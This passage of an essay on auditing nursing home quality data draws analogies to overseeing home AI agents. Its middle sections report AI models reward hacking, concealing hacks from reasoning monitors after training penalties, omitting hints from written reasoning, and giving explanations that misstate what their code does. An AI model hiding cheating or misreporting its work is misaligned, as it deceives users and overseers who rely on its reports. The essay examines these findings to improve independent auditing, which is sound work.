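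On January 28, 2026, CMS replaced the measure with one that also uses claims data. Claims reveal drugs that the home left out of its assessments and drugs that a resident took outside the seven days each assessment covers. CMS also checks schizophrenia diagnoses against claims before it excludes a resident. CMS calculated that the national rate would rise from 14.64 to 16.98 percent, so the old figure was about 14 percent too low. The gap doesn't measure cheating, because a home could follow the rules and still not report drugs taken outside the seven days.

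The new measure is harder to game, but some billing claims are more independent of the nursing home than others. A hospital that bills for a broken hip has no stake in the home's star rating, but a schizophrenia diagnosis on a bill may come from a doctor who works with the home, perhaps the same medical director who put it in the chart. The bill would then match the chart even if the diagnosis were wrong.

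### CMS's new checks on assessments

CMS has also started to check MDS assessments more generally. Its *Data Validation Process* (2025) announced that the checks would begin on January 1, 2026, with homes chosen at random. According to LeadingAge, CMS can pick up to 1,500 homes a year, about a tenth of the total, and ask each for the medical records behind up to 10 assessments. A home that doesn't send them within 45 days loses 2 percent of its Medicare payments for the year, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Delays the Start of the SNF Data Validation Process Timeline*. The penalty does not apply to mistakes in the records.

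This should work reasonably well for common errors. If a home gets something wrong in 20 percent of its assessments, a random sample of 10 will include at least one error about 89 percent of the time. It will work badly for serious falls, which are rare. If a home files 500 assessments a year and two of them omit a serious fall, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of those two about 4 percent of the time. Even then, the auditor will see the omission only if someone wrote the fall in the chart.

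Matching hospital claims to assessments avoids both problems, at least for falls that lead to a hospital stay, and CMS can do it for every home without requesting charts. Better data on falls are also becoming more important because the long-stay rate will begin to affect Medicare payments in 2027, giving homes a new reason to keep it low.

CMS is redesigning the falls measure to include claims. In its comments on the 2025 study, it described a version that checks the claims for a major injury when the home has recorded a fall. A wider version would also count falls that appear only in the claims, and an expert panel split evenly between the two. The narrower version would give homes a reason not to record falls at all, because a fall that a nurse recorded without knowing about the fracture would raise the home's rate, but an unrecorded fall would not. The specifications that CMS released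 in November 2025 use both the homes' records and the claims to identify falls as well as injuries, so it may have avoided this problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General still lists both of its recommendations from the nursing home study as unimplemented, although CMS agreed with them.

### Lying, error and selective attention

Neither study of falls investigated why operators failed to report them. Operators generally blame timing and paperwork. They say that the hospital finds the fracture after the resident has left the home, nobody tells the home, and the nurse who fills in the assessment has to apply complicated coding rules to an incomplete chart. This explanation is consistent with the finding that falls were reported more often for long-stay residents. But it doesn't fully excuse the missing reports, because CMS expects homes to correct an assessment when they learn more, and a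 home that sends someone to the hospital can call to ask what was wrong.

Some staff knowingly record false information. The false schizophrenia diagnoses are the clearest case, since forgetfulness wouldn't lead staff to record a rare illness for a particular group of residents. CMS tells inspectors to refer a home for investigation if they find wrong coding for three or more residents and indications that the person who signed the assessment knew it was wrong.

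There is also a middle ground, selective attention. Suppose a manager checks whether every major injury on the home's list meets the definition, but never looks for falls missing from the list. The manager removes a few doubtful cases each year and adds none. The published rate is then too low, even though every decision is defensible and nobody has written anything false.

An auditor can partly distinguish these causes by checking for both omitted and wrongly reported injuries. The inspector general's office started from hospital claims, so it could find only omissions. If it had also looked for reported major injuries with no supporting medical evidence, it could have seen whether homes make mistakes that hurt their own ratings. Honest confusion about the definition should produce some of those, such as a bad bruise coded as a major injury. Omissions would still be more common, because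 staff are more likely to forget an injury than to invent one. But if hardly any mistakes hurt the home, confusion alone is an unlikely explanation.

Error, lying and selective attention need different remedies. Training helps with error, and penalties for false entries deter lying. Neither does much about selective attention, because the staff understand the rules and haven't broken them. The best remedy for selective attention is probably to start from a list that the operator didn't make.

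### Developers' own incident counts

An AI agent's mistake has to pass through at least as many steps before it appears in a developer's figures. Suppose an agent pays a heating bill twice. Someone in the household has to notice, realize that the agent was responsible and complain to the developer instead of the bank. An employee or another AI model must then classify the complaint as an incident, and the developer has to decide to publish it. OpenAI has a public page for what it calls misalignment reports and notices. That is a good practice, but the company chooses what to include.

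Raw counts can therefore rank developers in the wrong order, just as reported fall rates can misrank nursing homes. If one developer's agent makes 400 wrong payments and the developer records 70 percent of them, the published count is 280. If another developer's agent makes 600 and the developer records 30 percent, the count is 180, and the second developer looks better because its complaints process misses more of the errors.

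An auditor could copy the inspector general's method. With the households' consent, the auditor would collect disputed card payments for purchases an agent made and check whether each appears in the developer's incident log. If 300 of 500 are missing, the developer has failed to record 60 percent of incidents of that kind. With some further assumptions, the auditor could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Repair invoices and hospital records could be used in the same way to check reports of damage and injuries caused by robots. But no outsider keeps a record of a medicine reminder that never came, so the auditor should say which of a developer's figures have been checked against outside records.

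The antipsychotic case suggests that auditors should look closely at what a developer leaves out of its error rates. Errors the user approved are an obvious exclusion. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong purchases in a million and the developer excludes 600 because someone tapped a button to approve them. The rate falls from 0.1 to 0.04 percent, even if most of those people tapped without reading. The exclusion is reasonable in principle, as it was for schizophrenia, but the developer designs the approval screen and decides what counts as approval. An auditor should publish the rate with and without such exclusions, and ask for the records if the excluded share grows.

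### An agent's account of its own work

Home AI agents also report on themselves. When an agent tells a user that it canceled a subscription or bought the cheapest detergent, the user will usually believe it. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read this for signs of trouble. Both can help an auditor, but the model writes them, so they are more like the MDS, which is self-reported, than a hospital bill, which is an outside record.

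Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to a summary in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). That model is old now, and reading a model's reasoning can still help. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

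A newer example concerns a model's description of its finished work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat. It almost never appeared to. When an automated grader flagged some of its solutions, peralice read the model's explanations and at first suspected that the grader was faulty. The code showed that the grader was right, because the model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference mattered. Peralice calls this quick test very tentative, but the explanations misled someone who was looking for cheating. A person who only wants to know whether the groceries are coming is much less likely to notice a false report.

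Auditors should check an agent's statements against records that the model didn't write. If an agent reports that it canceled a subscription, the supplier's confirmation or next month's bank statement can show whether it did. An activity log is much more useful if separate software records each action as it happens than if the model writes a summary afterward.

### When the penalty falls on disclosure

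If an agent admits to something bad, a developer may be tempted to train it not to do so again. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) contains a useful warning about this. It describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

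Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. If that rise means 26 percent more hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the model's output would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a small improvement while the total rose.

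Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer act on it. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. But Google was analyzing one small existing run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in an agent that people use at home. Earlier OpenAI research found a similar effect. When the company penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning, cheating decreased but continued, and the model stopped mentioning it.

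A falls measure based only on the MDS has the same flaw, since a nursing home's rate rises only when it reports a fall. Managers and models respond to penalties through very different processes, but both can avoid them by saying less. The remedy is to penalize the event itself, which requires detecting it without relying on self-reports. Hospital claims can reveal broken hips this way. In training, a developer can have a grader judge the model's actions and results without seeing its reasoning, though the grader will miss some hacks.

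Overseers can't simply forgive everything that an operator or developer admits, or disclosure would become a way to escape responsibility for serious harm. They can make hiding cost more. Suppose that a disclosed incident costs a developer *d*, a hidden one costs *h* if an auditor finds it, and the chance of finding it is *q*. A developer that cares only about its expected costs will disclose if

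*d* < *q* × *h*.

If the auditor finds half of the hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than twice the penalty for disclosing it. If the auditor finds 4 percent, as in the example of the 500 assessments, the penalty has to be more than 25 times as large. Few regulators could impose such a penalty, and few courts would accept it. Improving detection is therefore more useful than raising fines. But this penalty rule affects only developers that already know about their incidents, so it gives them no reason to look for ones they haven't found.

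Rewarding disclosure also has problems. OpenAI found that an internal model sometimes added warnings or disclosures with its training in mind. If training rewards admitting faults, a model may learn to admit many trivial ones, and a user who sees five admissions a day will stop reading them.

A developer could also penalize disclosure by accident, even if it leaves the agent's reasoning alone. Suppose an agent tells a woman that it ordered the wrong size of incontinence pads, and she gives the conversation a thumbs-down. Another agent makes the same mistake, says nothing and gets a thumbs-up because the parcel hasn't arrived yet. If the developer trains on these ratings, its next model will probably admit fewer mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this in home AI agents. An auditor could test for it by having a shop send the wrong item, showing the agent the delivery note, and comparing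 how often successive versions tell the user.

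## How star ratings combine the measures and what they reward

A family comparing nursing homes will probably start with the overall star rating and may never look at the fall rates or nurse hours behind it. How much an unreported fall or an invented nurse hour matters to that family depends on how CMS combines its measures into the rating.

### From three ratings to one

CMS launched the ratings in December 2008. A year earlier, at a congressional hearing, Senator Ron Wyden had asked why choosing a nursing home was harder than buying a washing machine. The calculation starts with the home's stars for inspections. Five stars for staffing add one star to this and one star for staffing takes one away, and quality measures work the same way:

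overall stars = *I* + *s* + *q*,

where *I* is the inspection rating, and *s* and *q* are +1 for a five-star rating, −1 for a one-star rating and 0 for anything else. The total can't go above five or below one. A home with one inspection star can gain only one more, however good its other ratings are. In 2019 CMS also began capping the inspection rating at two stars for homes that carry its abuse icon, which limits them to four overall. Until July 2022, as CMS notes in its guide, four stars for staffing could also earn the extra star.

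| Home | Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Home A's inspection results are better than those of between 43 and 67 percent of homes in its state. It has the same overall rating as home B, whose inspection results are in the best tenth. Home C had better inspection results than A and is above average on every measure, but its overall rating is one star lower.

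Moving between two and four stars for staffing or quality measures also has no effect on the overall rating. A home gains an overall star by going from four stars to five for staffing, but gains nothing by going from two to four. A manager who cares mainly about the overall rating will therefore work hardest on a staffing or quality rating that is just short of five stars or at one star.

There is a reasonable case for the rule because it gives most weight to inspections, the one part that outsiders observe directly. Home A may also really have excellent staffing and healthy residents, and CMS publishes the three separate ratings. But A's last two stars come from payroll data that the home submits and from quality measures that rely heavily on its own assessments.

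### Rising stars in California

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, asked whether homes deserved such extra stars. They studied 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes still reported their own staffing on the old form. Over those years, the share of homes with four or five stars rose from about 40 to 60 percent for quality measures and from 35 to 55 percent overall. Inspection ratings couldn't rise overall, because CMS gives each inspection rating to a fixed share of each state's homes.

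Homes had good reason to want more stars. Average profit was $10.44 per resident per day at homes with three stars overall and $16.88 at homes with five. For a home with 87 residents, the average in the sample, the difference comes to about $205,000 a year. Some of the difference probably has causes other than the stars, such as five-star homes being in richer areas.

Han and colleagues found that homes with more profit to gain were more likely to gain stars from their self-reported scores. Part of this association follows from how they calculated the possible profit gain, which weakens the evidence. They used each home's inspection rating, so a home with five inspection stars had no profit to gain by definition, and it also had no room to rise. A home with three inspection stars had the most profit to gain and could rise by two stars.

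They also found a correlation of only about 0.2 between self-reported and inspection ratings in the same year, and −0.09 between self-reported ratings and the next year's inspection ratings. If homes had really improved, inspectors would probably have noticed some of it. But inspections are noisy, and they cover kitchens, infection control and residents' rights as well as the outcomes in the quality measures, so the correlation could be low even if homes reported honestly.

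The comparison with complaints to the state is more informative. Homes with five stars overall averaged 2.4 complaints if inspectors had also given them five, but 4.1 if inspectors had given them three. Homes with three stars both from inspectors and overall averaged 4.6. So homes that gained two stars had only slightly fewer complaints than those that stayed at three, and the differences among homes with three inspection stars could have been due to chance. But among homes with four inspection stars, those that rose to five overall averaged 2.8 complaints and those that stayed at four averaged 3.5, and the difference between homes that rose and those that didn't was statistically significant.

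This test has weaknesses too. It uses raw complaint counts, so a large home will tend to have more complaints than a small one that gives the same quality of care. Complaint investigations also count toward the inspection rating, so complaints would probably track inspection stars more closely than stars based on self-reported data, even if every home reported honestly.

To estimate how many homes inflated their ratings, Han and colleagues picked out 1,345 yearly records that looked honest. In these, the overall rating was no higher than the inspection rating, and the home had fewer complaints than was typical for its self-reported scores. They used these records to build a model that predicts a home's rating from its size, ownership and other features, and applied it to the other 3,033 records. In 184 of those, or 6 percent, the actual rating was above the highest plausible one. With a looser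 standard, the figure was 379, or 12.5 percent. These are about 4 and 9 percent of all the records.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how many homes cheated. The "honest" group contains no home that gained stars from staffing or quality measures, so the prediction wasn't based on any homes that had earned those stars. It would flag both a home with unusually good staffing and one that lied about its staffing, and it would miss a home that inflated its scores to a level normal for its type. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe inflation directly and had to infer it from groups of homes.

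The rival explanation is that care improved. Once homes knew what CMS counted, they could train staff to prevent pressure sores or keep better charts, and neither would necessarily lead to fewer complaints or a cleaner inspection. Probably both misreporting and better care contributed, and these data can't show how much of each. Comparing assessments with hospital bills gives much better evidence of misreporting, because it checks individual falls. The California staffing results are also out of date, since payroll data have replaced the form.

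### Improving what the public can see

Even a rating built on accurate figures can mislead if homes neglect whatever it leaves out. Susan Lu studied this in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), using the federal government's 2002 decision to publish quality measures for individual homes. Scores improved on the published measures but got worse on other, unpublished ones.

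The likely reason is that staff time is limited. If a manager moves an hour of nursing time a day to preventing pressure sores, which are reported on a public website, other care loses that hour, perhaps help with walking. Better record-keeping could explain some of the improvement in the published scores, but it is less likely to explain why the unpublished ones got worse, so at least some homes had probably shifted effort. A home's rating can then rise while its overall care stays the same or declines.

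Publishing the ratings also works partly as intended. Han and colleagues cite a finding by Werner and colleagues that one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share after the star ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. Without that response from families, homes would have less reason to improve. But the same pressure that encourages real improvement also encourages homes to neglect care that the published measures don't cover and to report false data.

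### Thresholds that rise by half the improvement

If scores for quality measures keep rising, most homes will eventually have five stars for quality measures and the rating will stop being useful. To prevent this, CMS is supposed to raise the points needed for each star rating every six months, by half of the average improvement since the last increase. LeadingAge traces this policy to March 2019. In practice the intervals vary. The July 2026 increase used the improvement from January 2025 to April 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026).

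If the average home gains 40 points, the threshold rises by 20. A home with the average gain still gets 20 points closer to the next star, but one whose score stays the same ends up 20 points further away. Plante Moran's *CMS updates five star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warns that homes can therefore lose stars without any decline in quality. A home that drops from five stars to four for quality measures, or from two to one, can also lose a star overall.

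CMS presumably chose half as a compromise. If thresholds rose by the full amount, homes as a group could never gain stars by improving, and if thresholds never rose, the ratings would bunch at the top. Regular small increases are also easier on homes than the larger, irregular ones CMS made before.

The rule slows the rise in ratings, but it can't tell better care from better-looking records. Suppose that five stars require 1,000 points and that two homes, which together are typical of the country, have exactly 1,000 each. Both improve their care enough to gain 10 points. The second also stops recording some of its falls and gains another 60. The average gain is

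(10 + 70) / 2 = 40 points,

so the threshold rises to 1,020. The honest home has 1,010 points and loses its fifth star, while the other has 1,070 and keeps it. When enough homes inflate their scores, the rule makes honesty more expensive for the rest.

CMS could reduce this problem by looking separately at measures that use only claims data. If self-reported scores rose by 40 points and claims-based scores by 5, CMS would have reason to doubt much of the self-reported increase. It would still need to check whether the two sets of measures cover problems that are equally easy to fix.

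### Shorter inspections for homes with good scores

Since September 2026, the overall rating has also been one factor in how closely inspectors examine a home. CMS's *Nursing Homes* justifies the shorter, risk-based inspections partly by citing the inspection budget, which has stayed flat since 2015 and is now worth at least a quarter less after inflation.

Hall Render's *CMS Implements Nationwide Risk-Based Surveys For Higher-Performing Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026) lists everything a home needs in order to qualify. The evidence comes from several places:

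| Requirement | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Five stars overall | Inspectors, payroll data, assessments and claims |
| At least three stars for staffing | The home's payroll data |
| An inspection score no worse than the state median | State inspectors |
| No citation in the last cycle for actual harm, immediate jeopardy or substandard quality of care | State inspectors |
| A standard inspection in the last 18 months | State records |
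| No failed audit of staffing data or resident assessments | CMS's auditors |
| Fewer than two residents aged 65 or over with a schizophrenia diagnosis added after admission | The home's assessments |
| No staffing waiver, no new owner since the last standard inspection, and no candidacy for CMS's program for persistently poor homes | Government records |

Self-reported scores can determine whether a home qualifies for a short inspection. A home with four stars for inspections, three for staffing and four for quality measures has four overall and gets a full inspection. If its quality measures rise to five stars, it has five overall and can get the short one. About 10 percent of homes have five inspection stars, but CMS estimates that 12 percent of all homes qualify for the short inspection. So at least a sixth of the qualifying homes, and probably many more, got their fifth overall star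 from staffing or quality measures.

Several of the requirements limit this, though some have less effect than they seem to. A home can't reach five stars overall without at least three for inspections, which already puts it in the best 57 percent of its state. Requiring a score no worse than the median excludes only about another 7 percent of homes. The requirement not to have failed an audit affects only homes that have been audited, and CMS's new checks on assessments reach at most about a tenth of homes a year. The schizophrenia rule is better because it covers a known trick in every home, but a home could avoid it by recording the diagnosis at admission.

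The state must also check for recent trouble before a short inspection starts. A home gets a full inspection instead if it has a new citation for abuse at any level or for actual harm or worse, a pending report of immediate jeopardy, or more than three other pending reports that the state considers at least medium priority. This check is useful because it relies on newer information than the stars. However, Hall Render notes that incidents a home reports itself can make it ineligible for the short inspection. A home that reports four incidents to a slow state agency may get a full inspection, while a home that reports none stays eligible for a short one. CMS could avoid this by not counting incidents that the home reported promptly, unless they involved serious harm.

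If a short inspection takes half the work of a full one and 12 percent of homes get it, the policy saves states 6 percent of the time they spend on standard inspections. If a short inspection uses a third as many inspectors and each stays half as long, the saving is 10 percent. Either saving is useful but modest, and states with the worst backlogs will save least, because homes qualify only if they had a standard inspection in the last 18 months. Talbot and colleagues found that 86 percent of homes in Alabama had gone at least two years without one, so at most 14 percent there can meet that requirement.

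CMS also expects the policy to improve care. A low staffing rating is one of the most common reasons homes fail to qualify, so a shorter inspection and a gold trophy icon on CMS's website give them a reason to hire. This is plausible, and staffing is a fairly good thing to reward because payroll data are harder to invent than a fall rate. LeadingAge, whose members stand to benefit, called the decision "a significant win" for residents, operators and regulators.

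LTCCC (2026) objects that a home's staff, managers or owners can change long before its ratings do, and that performance measures identify bad homes better than good ones. The second point is important because a home with terrible scores almost certainly has problems, but a home with good scores may be good or may have problems that nobody has caught. LTCCC wants CMS to make every inspection more efficient, for example by directing inspectors to data on falls and hospital stays. That would help, but it's unlikely to free enough time on its own, and with a fixed budget, more inspection of the worst homes still means less inspection elsewhere.

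Consumer Voice, an advocacy group, compared the list of qualifying homes with their recent citations. Kauffman reports that 173 of 1,699 homes, about 10 percent, had at least one citation related to abuse or neglect between April 2025 and July 2026. Inspectors cited 100 of them for failing to report incidents, 53 for failing to investigate properly and 42 for the abuse or neglect itself. Without the same figure for other homes, we can't tell whether 10 percent is high or low. But failure to report is a particularly bad sign, because it suggests that the home's record looks cleaner than it should. CMS gives the absence of abuse citations as an example of a possible sign of higher quality, but its screening rules don't require it.

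The policy may also reinforce itself, because if a short inspection finds fewer problems, the home gets fewer points and a better inspection rating, and is more likely to qualify again. The listed criteria don't require a full inspection after one or more short ones. CMS could address this by giving full inspections to a random fifth of the qualifying homes, about 340 a year, and comparing the results with those of short inspections. If full inspections found serious problems in 5 percent of homes and short ones in 3 percent, about three years of data would probably be enough to show the difference. However, independent checks are becoming scarcer. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* reports that CMS told states to expect fewer federal validation inspections in fiscal 2026 because of the 2025 government shutdown.

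Homes have already begun to use the trophy in their marketing. The Lake Sun's *Arrowhead Senior Living earns rare gold trophy distinction* (2026) says a Missouri home received "a gold trophy of excellence", one of 22 in the state. The trophy actually marks homes eligible for a shorter inspection. LTCCC calls the trophies a warning sign, which seems too strong, since these homes are probably better than average. But five of the requirements for the trophy concern paperwork, ownership or timing, and families could already see the star ratings.

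### Labels and lighter audits for home AI agents

Product labels already cover some of the devices that home AI agents run on. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, gives smart home devices one of four levels. The first two rely on the developer's own declaration, and the upper two require tests by an approved laboratory. A buyer can therefore tell from the level whether an outsider tested the product, which CMS's stars don't show. But the label covers only security, so a device with the top level could still give an older user the wrong medicine reminder.

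AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that appeared in 2025, is a closer model. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least every quarter. But it is mainly for businesses that buy agents, and they can negotiate with suppliers and watch the results in ways households can't.

A label for home agents should use the developer's own figures only to decide what to test, not to set the grade. Under CMS's formula, an agent that earned three stars in independent tests could reach five because of its developer's incident counts and satisfaction scores. Letting such figures lower the grade but never raise it would be safer for buyers, but it would give developers a strong reason to hide bad news.

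Lu's results suggest a second precaution. If developers know that the label depends on wrong purchases and late reminders, they will work on those and may neglect how the agent treats a confused person. An auditor could keep a large set of measures, choose some at random for each audit, and tell the developer which ones only afterward. This would make results harder to compare from year to year, so some measures should be used in every audit.

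The label's meaning should also stay the same over time. If a grade means that the agent gets fewer than one purchase in 10,000 wrong, the auditor shouldn't change that threshold because other agents have improved. A stricter standard should have a new name or year. An agent should lose its label, or at least its eligibility for a lighter audit, when the developer replaces the underlying model, just as a nursing home loses its eligibility for a short inspection when it changes owners.

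Auditors will want to spend less time on good agents, for the same reason that CMS does, but testing less makes them more likely to miss dangerous mistakes. If an agent makes such a mistake in one of every 500 tasks, an auditor who tests 1,500 tasks has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With 500 tasks, the chance falls to 63 percent. A missed fault can affect every household that uses the agent, so auditors should base the amount of testing more on the number of users and the harm the agent could do than on its past scores.

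Some measures should never earn a developer a lighter audit:

- Its own incident counts and error rates, because it can improve them by recording less.
- Scores on tests that the agent may have recognized, because they may show only how it behaves when it suspects a test.
- A clean record from earlier light audits, because those had less chance of finding anything.
- High user satisfaction or few complaints, because people can't object to a dearer seller or a missed reminder that they never learn about.

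Better grounds for reducing testing would be a series of full independent audits of the current model, or incident counts that an auditor has matched against bank disputes and suppliers' records. Even these should reduce testing only for ordinary tasks, such as grocery orders. Calls for help, medicines and large payments should get the full test every time. An agent that fails to relay 1 percent of calls for help would still relay all 300 calls in a test about one time in 20.

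## How regulators learn what happens when no inspector is present

A state agency can safely shorten its visits to highly rated homes only if someone else will report problems with care between visits. Residents, relatives and staff are there on the 360 days a year when inspectors are not. But they will tell a regulator about a problem only if they notice it, know whom to contact and think reporting it is worth the risk.

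### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain anonymously to the state about a nursing home. Agency staff sort the complaints by urgency. They must start investigating within days if a resident may be in immediate jeopardy and within weeks if the harm seems less grave. The mildest complaints can wait until the next standard inspection. Investigators arrive unannounced but look mainly into the problem reported.

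Complaints help investigators decide where to look. If a daughter reports that nobody answered her father's call bell on a particular Sunday night, the investigator can check who was on duty, read that night's notes and ask the man in the next bed. An inspector on a routine visit would probably never have picked that night to examine.

The main weakness of complaint investigations is delay. A bruise that fades in two weeks will be gone if the investigator arrives in the fourth. States confirm only about a third of the complaints they receive. Some of the rest are surely mistaken, but others are true and impossible to prove by the time someone looks. The National Academies note that states also have some discretion in how they run these investigations, so a low confirmation rate may reflect how investigators work as much as whether the complaints are true.

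Many residents never complain. A woman who needs an aide's help to reach the toilet has good reason not to annoy the aide. Federal rules forbid retaliation, but she could hardly prove that someone answered her bell slowly on purpose. A large number of complaints is a good reason to visit a home, but a small number may only mean that its residents have dementia and few visitors.

### Ombudsmen, staff and relatives

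Every state has a long-term care ombudsman program, which sends paid staff and trained volunteers to visit residents and try to resolve their problems. An ombudsman can talk to a resident alone and doesn't need a formal complaint to start. That helps with problems that residents would never report to a state agency, such as cold food or a roommate's television. The programs handle around 200,000 complaints a year and settle many by talking to the manager.

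Ombudsmen can't fine a home or order it to change anything, and they visit many homes only a few times a year. They also normally need the resident's consent before they tell inspectors who complained or about what, so an ombudsman may know about bad care and be unable to report it. The consent rule is probably still right, because residents would say less if they expected the manager to hear what they said.

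Aides see far more than any visitor. Federal law requires nursing home staff who suspect a crime against a resident to report it to the state and the police, within two hours if the resident has a serious injury and within 24 hours otherwise. The law also bars the home from retaliating against them, but it can't stop colleagues from refusing to help an aide lift residents. And an aide who has worked for years in a home where rough treatment is common may no longer see it as something to report.

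There is good evidence that formal reports miss a lot of abuse and neglect. In anonymous surveys from several countries, cited by the World Health Organization, about two in three care staff admitted to abusing or neglecting a resident during the past year. The surveys were few and small, and the figure includes shouting, but no regulator receives reports on anything like that scale. In 2019 the HHS inspector general's office examined emergency room bills with diagnoses that often point to abuse. It estimated that about one in five of these visits by nursing home residents involved possible abuse or neglect, and that homes had failed to report most of those cases to the state. Some of the injuries probably had innocent causes, but homes were also supposed to report injuries of unknown origin.

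Relatives can complain more freely than staff or residents because they don't depend on the home for wages or care. But they mostly see what happens during the day, and a manager can explain away what they find. The KFF Health News article *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* describes Jackie Hourigan, who had memory problems and lived in an assisted living facility in Minnesota. Her children often found her in bed in soaked clothes at midmorning. Her weight fell to 94 pounds, and she had unexplained bruises. The family complained in person, by phone and by email, but got excuses.

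### Cameras in residents' rooms

Hourigan's daughter Jean Peters then bought a cheap camera, and the sisters put it on top of their mother's refrigerator. They saw on their phones that she went for hours without anyone changing her. One aide berated her and handled her roughly. Another woke her for breakfast and left, although she couldn't open the heavy door to get to it. The family had already suspected most of this, but now they had evidence that a manager couldn't dismiss. They went to the police and sued. Peters later helped found a group that campaigned for the camera law Minnesota passed in 2019.

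At least 18 US states now have laws on cameras in long-term care residents' rooms. Nine had passed them by 2020 and nine more have since, according to KFF Health News, and other states are considering bills. California and Maryland have guidelines instead of laws, and New Jersey and Wisconsin lend cameras to worried families. Most of the laws require written consent from the resident and any roommates. Many also ban tampering with a camera or retaliating against a resident who uses one, and some require a sign warning staff and visitors.

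The consent rule protects roommates, but it also lets one roommate's refusal stop another from having a camera. When a resident has dementia, a relative or guardian usually has to decide, and that person may care more about safety than the resident would have. Clara Berridge, a gerontologist at the University of Washington, objects that cameras treat care workers as suspects. Supporters and opponents alike worry about filming people as they wash, dress and use the toilet. LeadingAge, the operators' association, adds that residents need privacy for visits about religious, legal and financial matters. Someone could switch the camera off at such times, but a resident with dementia or a busy aide is likely to forget.

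Nobody has shown that cameras improve care. Berridge says that supporters of these bills have cited "zero research", and a good study would be hard to do because families who install cameras differ from those who don't. Cameras are clearly useful for proving a suspicion about one room, but they are much weaker for monitoring a whole home, since they cover only residents whose relatives can buy one and keep watching. Where the law requires a sign disclosing the camera, aides also know which rooms to be careful in.

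### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall, in the north of England, was a privately run, publicly funded hospital with 17 beds for adults with learning disabilities and autism. Its patients depended on staff much as nursing home residents do. In 2019 the BBC program *Panorama* broadcast an undercover reporter's film from the hospital. The film showed support workers taunting, intimidating and restraining patients, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes* (2023). The hospital closed, prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff, and a court found four of the nine guilty.

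England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) rated Whorlton Hall hospital "good" a year after one of its inspectors, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, had drafted a much more critical report. The BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse* (2020) describes his 2015 findings that the hospital had too few staff, trained them too little and didn't follow patients' care plans. The CQC never published his report.

Some of what inspectors found in 2015 now looks like a clear warning. When a committee of the UK Parliament questioned the commission, a member pointed out that patients hadn't known how to protect themselves from abuse. One patient's records included a note that the first step after an allegation against staff was to ignore it. Paul Lelliott, a senior official at the commission, replied that he had had no idea such abuse was happening there.

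The commission ordered two independent reviews. David Noble examined the unpublished report and concluded that withholding it was wrong. Managers had thought it badly written and short of evidence, but Stanley-Wilkinson said nobody had asked him to improve it. Noble's seven recommendations covered inspectors' notes, the information inspectors receive before a visit, and how the commission treats concerns from its own staff. According to CQC, Noble also found no evidence in 2015 that staff were abusing patients. Publishing the report might therefore not have exposed the abuse on its own, but it would have made a "good" rating a year later much harder to explain.

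Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, examined whether the commission could have recognized the abuse earlier. She found that inspectors had followed their procedures and still missed it (CQC, 2020). She recommended that the commission make more unannounced visits, including some in the evening and at weekends, publish reports faster, and respond better to allegations and whistleblowers. She also recommended that inspectors get clearer data on each service and give more weight to what patients and families tell them, and that the commission refuse to register isolated or unsuitable services.

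HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker* took its headline from the first of these. More surprise visits would probably have helped, but it's doubtful that they would have been enough. The BBC reports that official agencies made at least 100 visits to Whorlton Hall in the year before the abuse came to light. If each visit had had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that all 100 would fail is

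0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 percent.

If the visits were independent, the chance of detecting the abuse on each one must have been about 0.7 percent or less for 100 failures in a row to be as likely as not. More likely, the visits weren't independent and all failed for the same reason, which is that workers who taunt patients don't do it in front of officials. Another 50 visits of the same kind would have added little.

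The reporter succeeded because the staff took her for a colleague. Regulators can't easily do the same, because it means deceiving people and secretly filming patients in distress. But the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists other methods that Murphy thought might have detected the abuse, namely in-depth interviews with patients and families, closed-circuit cameras, and interviews with short-term staff who had since left. Interviews with former short-term staff probably reveal the most for the effort. A temporary worker who spent three weeks there has seen the night shift, left before getting used to it, and no longer needs the employer's goodwill.

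### Attendance and care in private homes

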